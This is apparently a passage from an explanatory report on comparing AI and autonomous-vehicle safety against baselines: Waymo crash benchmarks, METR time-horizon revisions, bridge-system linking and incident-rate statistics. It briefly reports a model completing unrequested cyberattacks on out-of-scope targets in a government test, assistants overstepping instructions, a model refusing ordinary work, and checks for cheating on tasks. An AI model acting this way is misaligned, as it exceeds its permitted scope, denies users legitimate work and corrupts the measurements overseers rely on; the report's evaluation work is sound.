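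#### When the service moves to new streets

Crash risk varies a lot by place, so a county average is a fair benchmark for Waymo's taxis only if they drive in the same places as everyone else. An earlier edition of Waymo's online safety hub listed the rate of serious-injury crashes for human drivers as 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) adjusts for location within a county by dividing the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's mileage there. The resulting benchmark rate is the expected count *E* divided by Waymo's total miles. For police-reported crashes in San Francisco, this "dynamic" benchmark was 8.08 per million miles, compared with a county average of 5.86. In the county that includes Phoenix, it was 4.91, compared with 4.31. A hypothetical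 San Francisco fleet with 4 such crashes per million miles would be 32% below the county average and 50% below the dynamic benchmark.

Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the dynamic benchmark was below the county average. Using the county average then would have overstated the taxis' safety. As Waymo expanded into the northeast of the city, where people crash more often, the dynamic benchmark rose above the county average and then levelled off. From that point, using the county average understated the taxis' safety.

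The company's first fleet in the Phoenix area stayed in the suburb of Chandler, where the dynamic benchmark was 1% above the county average. The benchmark was 14% above that average for a later fleet that also served downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale. The office company should likewise recalculate its expected count each quarter, using that quarter's mix of tasks.

Time of day matters too, because Waymo's taxis do much of their driving in the evening and at night. Chen and colleagues used San Francisco data from 2016 to compare human crash risk at different hours:

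| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Human crash rate relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Multiplying each relative rate by Waymo's share of miles and adding the results gives 1.08 with these rounded figures. Chen and colleagues report 1.07, so people driving at Waymo's hours would have about 7% more police-reported crashes than average. An evaluator can't multiply this by the 38% increase for location, because the two increases overlap. For example, streets with busy nightlife may account for part of both.

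Chen and colleagues lacked the data to adjust for both at once. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, later used a new source of data on human mileage to calculate benchmarks by hour and day of the week. Waymo (2026) also reports a comparison over 127 million miles, matched on location, day of the week and time of day together. The taxis were in 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, and 53% of that difference came between 8 pm and 4 am. By then, Waymo's safety record covered more than 220 million miles, and the company said it believed the findings still applied. Its experience in San Francisco and Phoenix is a good reason to recalculate the benchmark instead of assuming that they do.

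These studies mostly handle missing overlap by excluding places. Chen and colleagues dropped map cells with no recorded human mileage, which removed only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles, and they excluded Austin because Waymo had driven too little there. The safety hub's charts show only cities with enough Waymo miles for statistical comparison. This is sensible, but it leaves readers with no local comparison for a new city, where the system has the least experience.

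The same problem arises with new kinds of road. Waymo describes the hub's human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so they can't provide a reference rate for freeways. In his pricing paper, Jang treats each software release as a possible change in risk and notes that more than 90% of the 116 million miles studied came from three metropolitan areas. Splitting those miles further by software version and quarter leaves little data in each group.

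#### Objections to the human benchmarks

Waymo employees carried out much of this research, and most of their adjustments raise the human crash rate, which makes the taxis look better. An outside study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), instead compared driverless taxis with Uber drivers, who do the same job in the same city. In San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was lower than Uber's, while that of Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, was higher. But there were too few miles to conclude whether driverless cars were safer. The match was also imperfect because the Uber data came from 2020, a pandemic year, and the driverless data from 2022 and 2023.

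Chen and Shladover also criticised two earlier benchmarks. An early comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re relied on estimates of how far insured people drive, and combined San Francisco with Phoenix. Cruise's benchmark of one human crash every 15,414 miles may have counted some crashes twice, and its developers chose a higher rate than the one in which they had "high confidence". Kusano and colleagues used this same benchmark, equivalent to 64.9 crashes per million miles, for minor crashes.

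The 7.1-million-mile study partly answers these objections. It reports San Francisco and Phoenix separately, and its main conclusions are about police-reported and injury crashes, so they don't depend on the disputed figure. An outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found in 2026 that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years, according to Jang's study of crash types.

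Matching also doesn't determine which people the cars should be compared with. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the industry, its critics and its regulators use different standards. The general driving population includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Chen and Shladover discuss a stricter proposal, under which a company would be liable for a crash that an attentive and unimpaired driver would have avoided. They found it unclear how to apply this in practice. Calculating a crash rate for such drivers would require their mileage, and public mileage data don't record whether a driver was sober.

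The average driver is a useful benchmark for estimating how many crashes the taxis prevent by replacing ordinary driving, but less useful for deciding whether a particular crash was acceptable. Kusano and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than the general population's doesn't by itself establish that a system is free of unreasonable risk.

#### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most driverless-car companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Jang therefore compared the types of crash that occur, using 828 driverless-system incidents from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of crashes reported to the police. A language model sorted the incident descriptions into types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was between 23% and 46% of the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions. Single-vehicle crashes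 also made up a smaller share. These results can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

For rear-end crashes, Jang could use the number of times a car is hit from behind as a rough substitute for mileage. Every such crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so across all human drivers, cars strike as often as they are struck. The driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. This substitute works only if driving style doesn't affect how often a car is hit. If driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often as a result, the comparison makes them look better than they are.

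The comparison also shows how a company's own procedures can affect the data. In the full set of incidents, through 2026, the driverless car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Companies tow a driverless car that can't continue by itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, crashes while reversing seemed to be 10 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified as serious. An office company could make the same mistake if its new version paused after every error and the company counted each pause as an incident.

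Empty cars are an even bigger problem for comparisons of injuries. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but about half of the driverless cars had no passengers. Among driverless cars with passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. The corrected comparison is still imperfect because trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route, time and speed. Injury rates per mile have a similar weakness, because an empty taxi adds miles without putting a passenger at risk.

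### Running both models on the same work

Evaluators of language models can often avoid these adjustments by giving two models the same tasks. TNW reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had put GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same simulated cyber tests. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%.

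When the tasks, tools and safeguards are the same for both models, the evaluator can compare the rates directly, without calculating an expected count. Here, Astra's rate is about 4.6 times Sol's. Because the evaluators chose the situations, neither rate shows how often incidents happen in ordinary use. Estimating that would also require knowing how often customers put a model in a similar situation.

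Replaying past work gets closer to real use. The evaluator takes a sample of requests that customers gave the old version, runs the new version on them, and grades both versions' work by the same rules. This keeps the mix of customers, tasks and files the same. Waymo (2020) describes a similar method for its cars, replaying recorded driving in large-scale simulation to measure how its software performs.

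Replay gets harder once the new system does something different from the old one. If the old assistant asked which client a file was for, the customer's next recorded message answers that question. That message no longer makes sense if the new assistant doesn't ask, or asks something else. The evaluator can test one step at a time, starting each step from the recorded conversation, but each step then follows from the old model's decisions instead of the new one's, so the test misses mistakes that build up over a long task. Running the whole task requires a simulated customer and copies of the files and email accounts as they were at the time, so that the assistant can act without sending real messages.

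Replaying the requests can also give misleading results, because customers wrote them for the old model. People learn to work around what an assistant does badly by splitting a job into small pieces, repeating the instructions it tends to miss, and no longer asking for things it can't do. Replaying those requests can hide an improvement, since customers have already removed the difficult parts. It can also hide a new danger, because a request that spells out every step gives the new model few chances to overstep. The company's own standing instructions can cause similar trouble. For example, a warning that made the old model more careful may make the new one refuse ordinary work.

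The evaluator can check for this by running both models on the old requests and on recent requests that customers wrote for the new version. Suppose both models overstep their instructions on 12 of 1,000 old requests, but on 1,000 recent requests the old model oversteps on 30 and the new one on 14. If the company had tested only the old requests, it would have concluded that nothing had improved. The recent requests also include week-long tasks, so running the old model on enough of those would provide the reference rate missing from its record.

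## Connecting old results to a new test

The company runs both versions of the office assistant on the same recent requests to learn how they compare. Its scores for earlier versions come from an old test with different tasks and a different harness, so it can't compare them directly with the new scores.

The best solution is to run the earlier versions again on the new test. If the company can rerun only a few of them, it can use those few to work out how old scores convert to the new scale. Evaluators call this linking, and a system run on both tests is called a bridge system. If the conversion proves unreliable, the company should declare a break, which means starting a new series of scores and not comparing them with the old ones.

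### Running old systems again

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its estimates, with a new task suite and a new harness. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also revised 53 tasks, and for 26 of those it changed its estimate of how long a person needs. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. METR also replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed.

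METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had older estimates. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so a rerun would partly have tested that software. METR also skipped models that had been far behind the best when they came out, because they were unlikely to affect the trend.

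The time required is another reason to be selective. METR first tries harnesses on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each test task. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but breakdowns, faulty tasks and checks for cheating usually stretch the process to at least one or two weeks.

METR published old and new estimates for seven models:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
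|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes without any change to the model. The longer suite also made the estimate more precise, reducing the upper end of its 95% interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

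METR also ran some models with only the tasks or only the harness changed, so readers can separate the two effects. These are its results for o3, in minutes:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria (old harness) | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect (new harness) | 78 | 119 |

Switching to the new harness lowered o3's time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised it by 22 minutes with the old harness and by 41 minutes with the new one. For Opus 4.5, the new harness alone lowered the horizon from 289 to 270 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. METR concluded that the tasks and random noise explained most of the changes in its estimates. An evaluator who changes two things at once should test at least a few systems in all four combinations of old and new, as METR did with o3.

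The revision also raised the estimated speed of progress, because it lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means horizons grow 6.9-fold in a year instead of 4.6-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two trends measure slightly different things.

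### Linking through bridge systems

Suppose the office company measures each version by the length of job it completes half the time, counted in the minutes a clerk would need. Three old versions have taken both tests (all figures are invented):

| Bridge system | Old test | New test | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60 | 75 | 1.25 |
| Version B | 120 | 150 | 1.25 |
| Version C | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |

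All three score 25% higher on the new test. The latest version was run only on the new test and scored 600 minutes, which converts to 480 minutes on the old scale (600 ÷ 1.25).

However, the strongest bridge system scored only 300 on the new test, so the company has no evidence that the same ratio holds at 600. The old test may have had so few jobs longer than four hours that it couldn't have measured the latest version. The company can be fairly confident that the latest version would score above 240 on the old scale, but it should label the 480 as an extrapolation.

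To test the link, the company can leave out one bridge system and check whether the others predict its score. Without version C, A and B give a ratio of 1.25, which correctly predicts that C will score 300 on the new test. If C had scored 360 instead, the prediction would have been 17% too low. The latest version's score of 600 would convert to 480 with the ratio from A and B, but to 400 with C's ratio of 1.5. Leaving out the strongest bridge system is usually the most informative check, because new systems tend to score higher than it does.

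Real bridge systems are less tidy. Below is the same check on METR's five more recent models, using the geometric average of the other four models' ratios to predict each new horizon:

| Model left out | Predicted new horizon (minutes) | Actual new horizon (minutes) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 364 | 320 | +14% |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 214 | −25% |
| o3 | 114 | 121 | −6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 107 | 101 | +6% |
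| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71 | 60 | +18% |

A link with errors of this size can show that one model's horizon is three times another's, but not that it is 15% longer. The errors would probably be larger if the two suites didn't share so many tasks.

The link is much less accurate outside the range of these five models. On average, their horizons rose by 23%. Applying that increase to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives a predicted new horizon of 10.4 minutes, almost three times the actual 3.6. For the March 2023 version, the prediction is nearly twice the actual figure. Both versions are weaker than the five models, but extrapolating to stronger models is no safer.

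#### Choosing bridge systems

Bridge systems should come from more than one developer. METR compared the two harnesses on the old tasks using two OpenAI models and three Anthropic models. On average, the OpenAI models' horizons were 26% shorter on Inspect, while the Anthropic models' were 10% longer. An evaluator with bridge systems from only one of the companies would have corrected the other company's scores in the wrong direction. Some of this is noise, since the horizons have wide intervals, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. The difference almost disappeared when METR ran GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new tasks.

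A system that scores near the top of either test is a poor bridge between them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide interval because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. An estimate that uncertain could be consistent with almost any conversion between old and new scores.

ARC Prize's two harnesses show the same problem. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the Standard harness and 100% on the Provider Adapter, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 54.9% and 98.2%. The gap between the models is about 15 points on the Standard harness but less than 2 on the Provider Adapter, so one point of noise on the Provider Adapter would shift a score converted to the Standard harness by about 9 points.

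#### Linking through shared tasks

If no old system still runs, the evaluator may be able to use tasks that appear in both tests. METR kept 155 of its original 170 tasks and left 102 of those unchanged. An evaluator could compare a withdrawn model's recorded results on those 102 tasks with a new model's, after allowing for the change of harness.

Strong models now often find the tasks kept from an old test easy, so those tasks may not separate the new systems. Some may also have leaked into training data. METR checked for this by leaving out the roughly 15% of its suite that is public. Most time horizons moved by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate. An evaluator who uses shared tasks to connect old and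 new results should therefore repeat the comparison without the public ones.

### Putting two tests on one scale

When each test has many separate tasks, evaluators can link the tests with an item-response model. In its logistic form, the probability that system *m* passes item *i* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the item separates weak systems from strong ones. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of passing. The simpler model used earlier to check whether items change order fixes *a* at 1 for every item.

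Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities the same. This makes the zero point arbitrary, and two tests analysed separately will have unrelated zero points. Bridge systems let evaluators connect the two, because a system's ability should be the same whichever test it takes.

Suppose an evaluator sets zero at the average difficulty of each test's items, and all *a* values equal 1. Two bridge systems have abilities of 0 and 1 on the old test, and −1.2 and −0.2 on the new one, which has harder items. The evaluator adds 1.2 to every ability and difficulty on the new test, so that each bridge system has the same ability on both tests. A new model with an ability of 0.8 on the new test then has an ability of 2.0 on the old scale. It should pass an old item of difficulty 1 about 73%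 of the time, although the evaluator never ran it on that item.

The two bridge systems were 1 point apart on both tests, so shifting the scale was enough. If they had been half a point apart on the new test, the evaluator would have had to double the values on the new test's scale before shifting them. Evaluators can instead analyse both tests together and estimate a single ability for each bridge system from the start.

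METR estimates time horizons with a closely related model, in which difficulty is the logarithm of the time a task takes humans and ability is the logarithm of the horizon. Because human minutes provide the scale, two suites should in principle give an AI the same horizon without any linking. In January the horizons differed, partly because tasks that take people equally long can differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI.

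Xiao and colleagues object that the usual item-response methods assume test-takers' abilities follow a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable for thousands of students but doubtful for a few language models. These methods also give each system a single ability score, which works badly if a new tool helps with ledgers but not with contracts.

With few bridge systems, a simple link is often safer than a flexible one. METR found a similar pattern when it compared several curves for its time horizons. It tested each curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks and predicting a model's results on it. A single slope shared by all models predicted those results better than a separate slope for each.

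### How Epoch joins many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI uses an item-response model for its Epoch Capabilities Index, treating each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope. No model needs a score on every benchmark. Older models have scores on easy benchmarks, recent ones on hard benchmarks, and the models in between connect the two groups.

An old model's score can therefore change even if nobody runs it again. When Epoch adds a new model, that model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which then changes the estimated ability of every model tested on it. The changes can be small. OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one, a difference equal to about ten days of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. Epoch also fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5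 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so those two scores can't change. All the scores in a comparison should come from the same edition.

Companies' own versions of the index also make comparison harder. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version since August 2025. Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures use different indexes and periods, so they can't show that OpenAI is progressing faster than the industry.

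Forecasters have also linked the index to METR's time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, horizons would double about every 4.3 months. The rule comes from models METR has measured, and the longest 80% horizon Naam cites is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Others have used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, well beyond that range.

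Naam's main objection is that these estimates don't match real work. At 80% success, he puts the task length at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons converted from the index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even after a full tenfold correction, the converted horizons would still be about three or four times as long as Naam's.

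The rule of thumb could still link the index to METR's suite well, because both use clearly defined tasks that a computer can grade. Extending it to office or research work would require bridge systems that have done both kinds of task, with human times measured the same way.

### When only the analysis changes

In March 2026, METR changed its horizons again without running any model, because its software had included a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For example, suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, and there are too few long tasks to determine the rest of the curve. A curve with a slope of 1 would reach 50% at 4 hours, while a flatter curve with a slope of 0.8 would reach it at 5.7 hours.

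Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to shorten the horizons of weak models, so it had exaggerated the gap between old and new models. METR had kept the result of every attempt, so it could correct the horizons even of models it could no longer run. A change of analysis is therefore the easiest kind to handle, provided the evaluator applies it to every system.

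METR's page keeps the 1.0 and 1.1 series available side by side and dates each update, so readers can tell that the January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 came before the correction and the GPT-5.4 figure, added in April, came after it. Old numbers can still remain in the text around a chart. In an August 2026 copy of the page, the explanatory text lists GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours 17 minutes, which is close to the old suite's estimate, while the new suite's estimate was 3 hours 34 minutes.

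### Declaring a break

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. The 8-point drop reflects the change in the index, not a decline in the model.

One bridge system isn't enough to show how to convert other scores from the old version to the new one. Subtracting 8 points and reducing the score by 13% fit Astra's results equally well, but a model that scored 30 on the old version would convert to 22 by subtraction and 26 by percentage. Without more models scored on both versions, the safe choice is to treat the old and new scores as separate series.

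The index changed again within months. Zvi notes that OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 use version 5.0.1, and he describes the leading models as tied at 62, presumably on that version. Some or all of the 9-point difference between this score and Astra's 53 could come from the change in version.

In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard maths problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. An evaluator who has the old models' stored answers can regrade them where Epoch changed only the answer key, but has to rerun the old models on any problem where Epoch changed the question.

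Adding the same number of points to every old score wouldn't correct them. Suppose 20% of a test's answer key is wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly. Fixing the key would raise a perfect model's score from 80% to 100%, while a model that can solve a tenth of the problems would rise from 8% to 10%. The difference between them would grow from 72 to 90 points.

Evaluators sometimes join two series without linking them. For its trend since 2019, METR used old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new ones for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because the old and new trends share their three earliest points. Points at either end of a long trend have a large influence on its slope. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell sharply on the new suite, and the estimate for GPT-3.5 might have fallen too if METR had retested it. METR marks the three points on its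 chart and separately reports the trend since 2023, which is better evidence of what the new suite changed.

An evaluator who declares a break should label every score with the test version, leave a visible gap in the chart, and keep the old series available. The next break may come soon. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described its enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks again.

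### Before an old model disappears

To rerun a model, the evaluator needs access to the same version, a harness that still works with it, and the original settings. Somebody also has to pay for the runs and check them. For open-weight models, METR has to find a hosting company that runs them correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That prevents a model from being lost permanently but doesn't give outside evaluators a right to run it. An evaluator who depends on a closed model should ask its developer for continued research access before the model is withdrawn.

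Open-weight models are more dependable bridge systems because an evaluator can store a copy. METR has measured several, including gpt-oss-120b and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Open-weight models may be weaker than the systems an evaluator most wants to compare, so they can't replace a bridge system near the top of the scale.

For closed models, the evaluator should start running the old model for comparison as soon as the developer announces a withdrawal date, even if the new test isn't finished. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks using the old harness, before the models became unavailable. Those results are still useful because METR later found that the old and new harnesses gave similar time horizons on the new tasks.

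Good records can replace some reruns, but only if the evaluator keeps more than the final score:

| What to archive | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings, and time and computation limits | Running the same system again |
| Harness code, prompts and tool definitions | Running a new model under the old conditions |
| Every version of the tasks, answers and scoring rules | Telling whether old results need regrading or a rerun |
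| The result of every attempt | Correcting the analysis for all models at once |
| Full transcripts | Applying a new definition of cheating or of an incident |
| Human completion times, failed attempts and who attempted which task | Recalculating the human baseline |

Human records are easy to neglect. ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises METR's time horizons by 28 to 47%.

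The office company's transcripts contain its customers' files, so it may have to delete them after a few months. Before deleting them, it should score them under both the old and new definitions of an incident and keep the incident counts for each kind of task. It should also store a set of invented office tasks that contain no customer data, and run each version on them before withdrawing it.

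## Gathering enough evidence for a new baseline

After a break in its scores, the office company needs a new baseline. Suppose it wants to use the current version's incident rate on long unsupervised tasks. (All the company's numbers below are invented.) An error in that rate would carry over into every later comparison, so a baseline needs stronger evidence than an ordinary test result does.

A reviewer should ask for six things:

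| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy a reviewer | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal elicitation effort | A log of every prompt and setting tried on each system, with the final choice made on separate tasks | Weeks of tuning for the new system and default settings for the old one |
| Repeated runs | Several runs of at least a sample of tasks, with the spread reported | A single score without an interval |
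| Enough cases in each important stratum | Separate counts of tasks and incidents for each stratum | One overall rate |
| Known scoring error | The grader's results on cases with known answers | An AI grader that nobody has compared with human judgement |
| Independent check | Reruns and regrading by someone with no stake in the result | Only the team that built the system has read the transcripts |
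| Written scope and expiry condition | A dated list of permitted uses and of events that end the baseline | People quote the number without a version or date |

Official guidance covers only part of this. The most detailed recent document is *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK and the US. It recommends repeated trials, calculating the number of test items in advance, checking graders against human judgment, and keeping full logs. It says many of its practices also apply to agents, but it doesn't cover the interpretation of results, tests of agents that use tools over long tasks, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The office assistant's incident rate involves all three.

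The guidance builds on a January draft by NIST, the US standards agency. That draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a newer draft on evaluating uplift, meaning how much a system improves what people can do. The newer draft came out on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February.

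### Elicitation and scoring

Elicitation can inflate a score by chance if the evaluator keeps only the best result. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 200 tasks, and the system has a 60% chance of passing each task. The best of the 20 scores will average about 66.5%. If the old system gets only one prompt, the new one will seem about 6.5 points better on average, even if the two are equally capable.

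To avoid this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. The evaluator explores with 2 to 5 tasks, tunes on 70 to 80% of all the tasks, and uses the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. With 200 tasks, about 50 would remain for the final score, which would give a margin of error of 14 points. The Network notes that the number of tasks in the tuning set matters more than their share of the total, so an evaluator with many tasks should use most of them to measure the baseline.

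If the aim is to find out what each system can do, the prompts can differ. Each system should get a prompt that suits it, chosen with the same budget, and both should be scored by the same rules.

The evaluator also needs to know how often the grader is wrong. If it catches a share *s* of real incidents and wrongly flags a share *f* of clean tasks, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{s - f}$$

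Suppose the grader catches 80% of incidents and wrongly flags 3 in every 1,000 clean tasks. If it flags 11 tasks per 1,000, the true rate is about 10 per 1,000, because the missed incidents and false flags nearly cancel out. But if the true rate later halves to 5, the grader will flag about 7, so the measured rate will fall by about 36% when the true rate has fallen by 50%.

Staff can remove false alarms by reading every flagged transcript, but missed incidents are harder to find. If they read 300 random unflagged transcripts and find no incidents, up to 1% of unflagged tasks could still contain one. That is 10 per 1,000, as many as the company thinks it has in total.

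Planting known incidents is more efficient. A grader that finds all 20 planted incidents probably catches at least 86% of incidents like them, and one that finds all 60 probably catches at least 95%. The planted incidents have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Murray and colleagues tested a cybersecurity expert this way by falsifying 3 of the 12 probability estimates they sent for review, and the expert challenged all three. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who catches only 37% of errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

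Murray and colleagues also avoided benchmarks that use an AI grader, because changing the grader invalidates earlier results. A company that uses an AI grader should archive the grader's exact version with the transcripts.

An outside tester can find errors that the company's own staff share. The tester could rerun some tasks and grade transcripts without knowing which version produced them. The Network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so rerunning the model through a different provider is also useful. The tester could also keep some tasks secret so that developers can't train on them. NIST uses secret data for the same reason in a testing programme it announced in July, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

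### How many clean trials are enough

Some incidents are so serious that the company hopes to see none during the test. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no incidents in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 1 in 100. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, at the same confidence level, takes 30,000 trials without an incident. If one incident occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000, and with two it rises to about 63,000.

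A good system can easily fail such a test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an incident. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The company should therefore plan for more than the minimum number of trials and decide in advance how many incidents it will allow for each number of trials.

The company should also count every trial since the start. If it resets the count after each incident and waits for 30,000 clean trials in a row, a system with an incident rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 will eventually reach that run, after 190,000 trials on average. The company would then claim a lower rate than its full record supports.

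The bound applies only to the mix of tasks the company tested. If 300 of the 30,000 tasks involve confidential files, the company has shown only that the rate for those tasks is below 1 in 100. If the grader catches only 80% of incidents, the company needs 37,500 tasks instead of 30,000.

For more common incidents, the precision of the estimated rate depends mainly on how many incidents occur. With 100 incidents, the margin of error is about 20% of the rate, and with 400 it is about 10%. At a rate of 10 incidents per 1,000 tasks, a 20% margin requires 10,000 tasks in each stratum that matters.

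### Why repeated runs aren't new cases

An evaluator can get 30,000 trials by running 300 tasks 100 times each, but runs of the same task aren't independent. Suppose 1 task in 200 contains a trap, such as two clients with the same name, that the assistant falls into every time, so the true incident rate is also 1 in 200. A random set of 300 tasks has a 22% chance of containing no traps, in which case all 30,000 runs will be clean. The evaluator would then claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 50 times as high.

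Statisticians allow for this by estimating how many independent trials the runs are worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\text{tasks} \times m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. If *ρ* is 0, every run counts as an independent trial, and if it is 1, all the runs of a task count as one trial. With a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 runs count as about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 1 in 900. The formula is only approximate for rare incidents, and evaluators can't estimate *ρ* from a test without any incidents. A cautious evaluator would count each of the 300 tasks as one trial and claim only a rate below 1 in 100.

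Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistent a system is. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's work on evaluation statistics, separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tests. They were more consistent on each question in the test of word problems about tables than in the test of whether arguments were valid, but their performance also varied more from question to question.

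More runs would therefore help more on the second test. The variance of an average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nm}$$

for *n* questions with *m* runs each, where *σ*²<sub>B</sub> is the variance between questions and *σ*²<sub>W</sub> the variance within them. Take two invented tests with 100 questions and an average score of 83%. One run of either has a margin of error of 7.4 points. If 85% of the variance is between questions, ten runs reduce the margin only to 6.8 points. If the share is 28%, they reduce it to 4.4.

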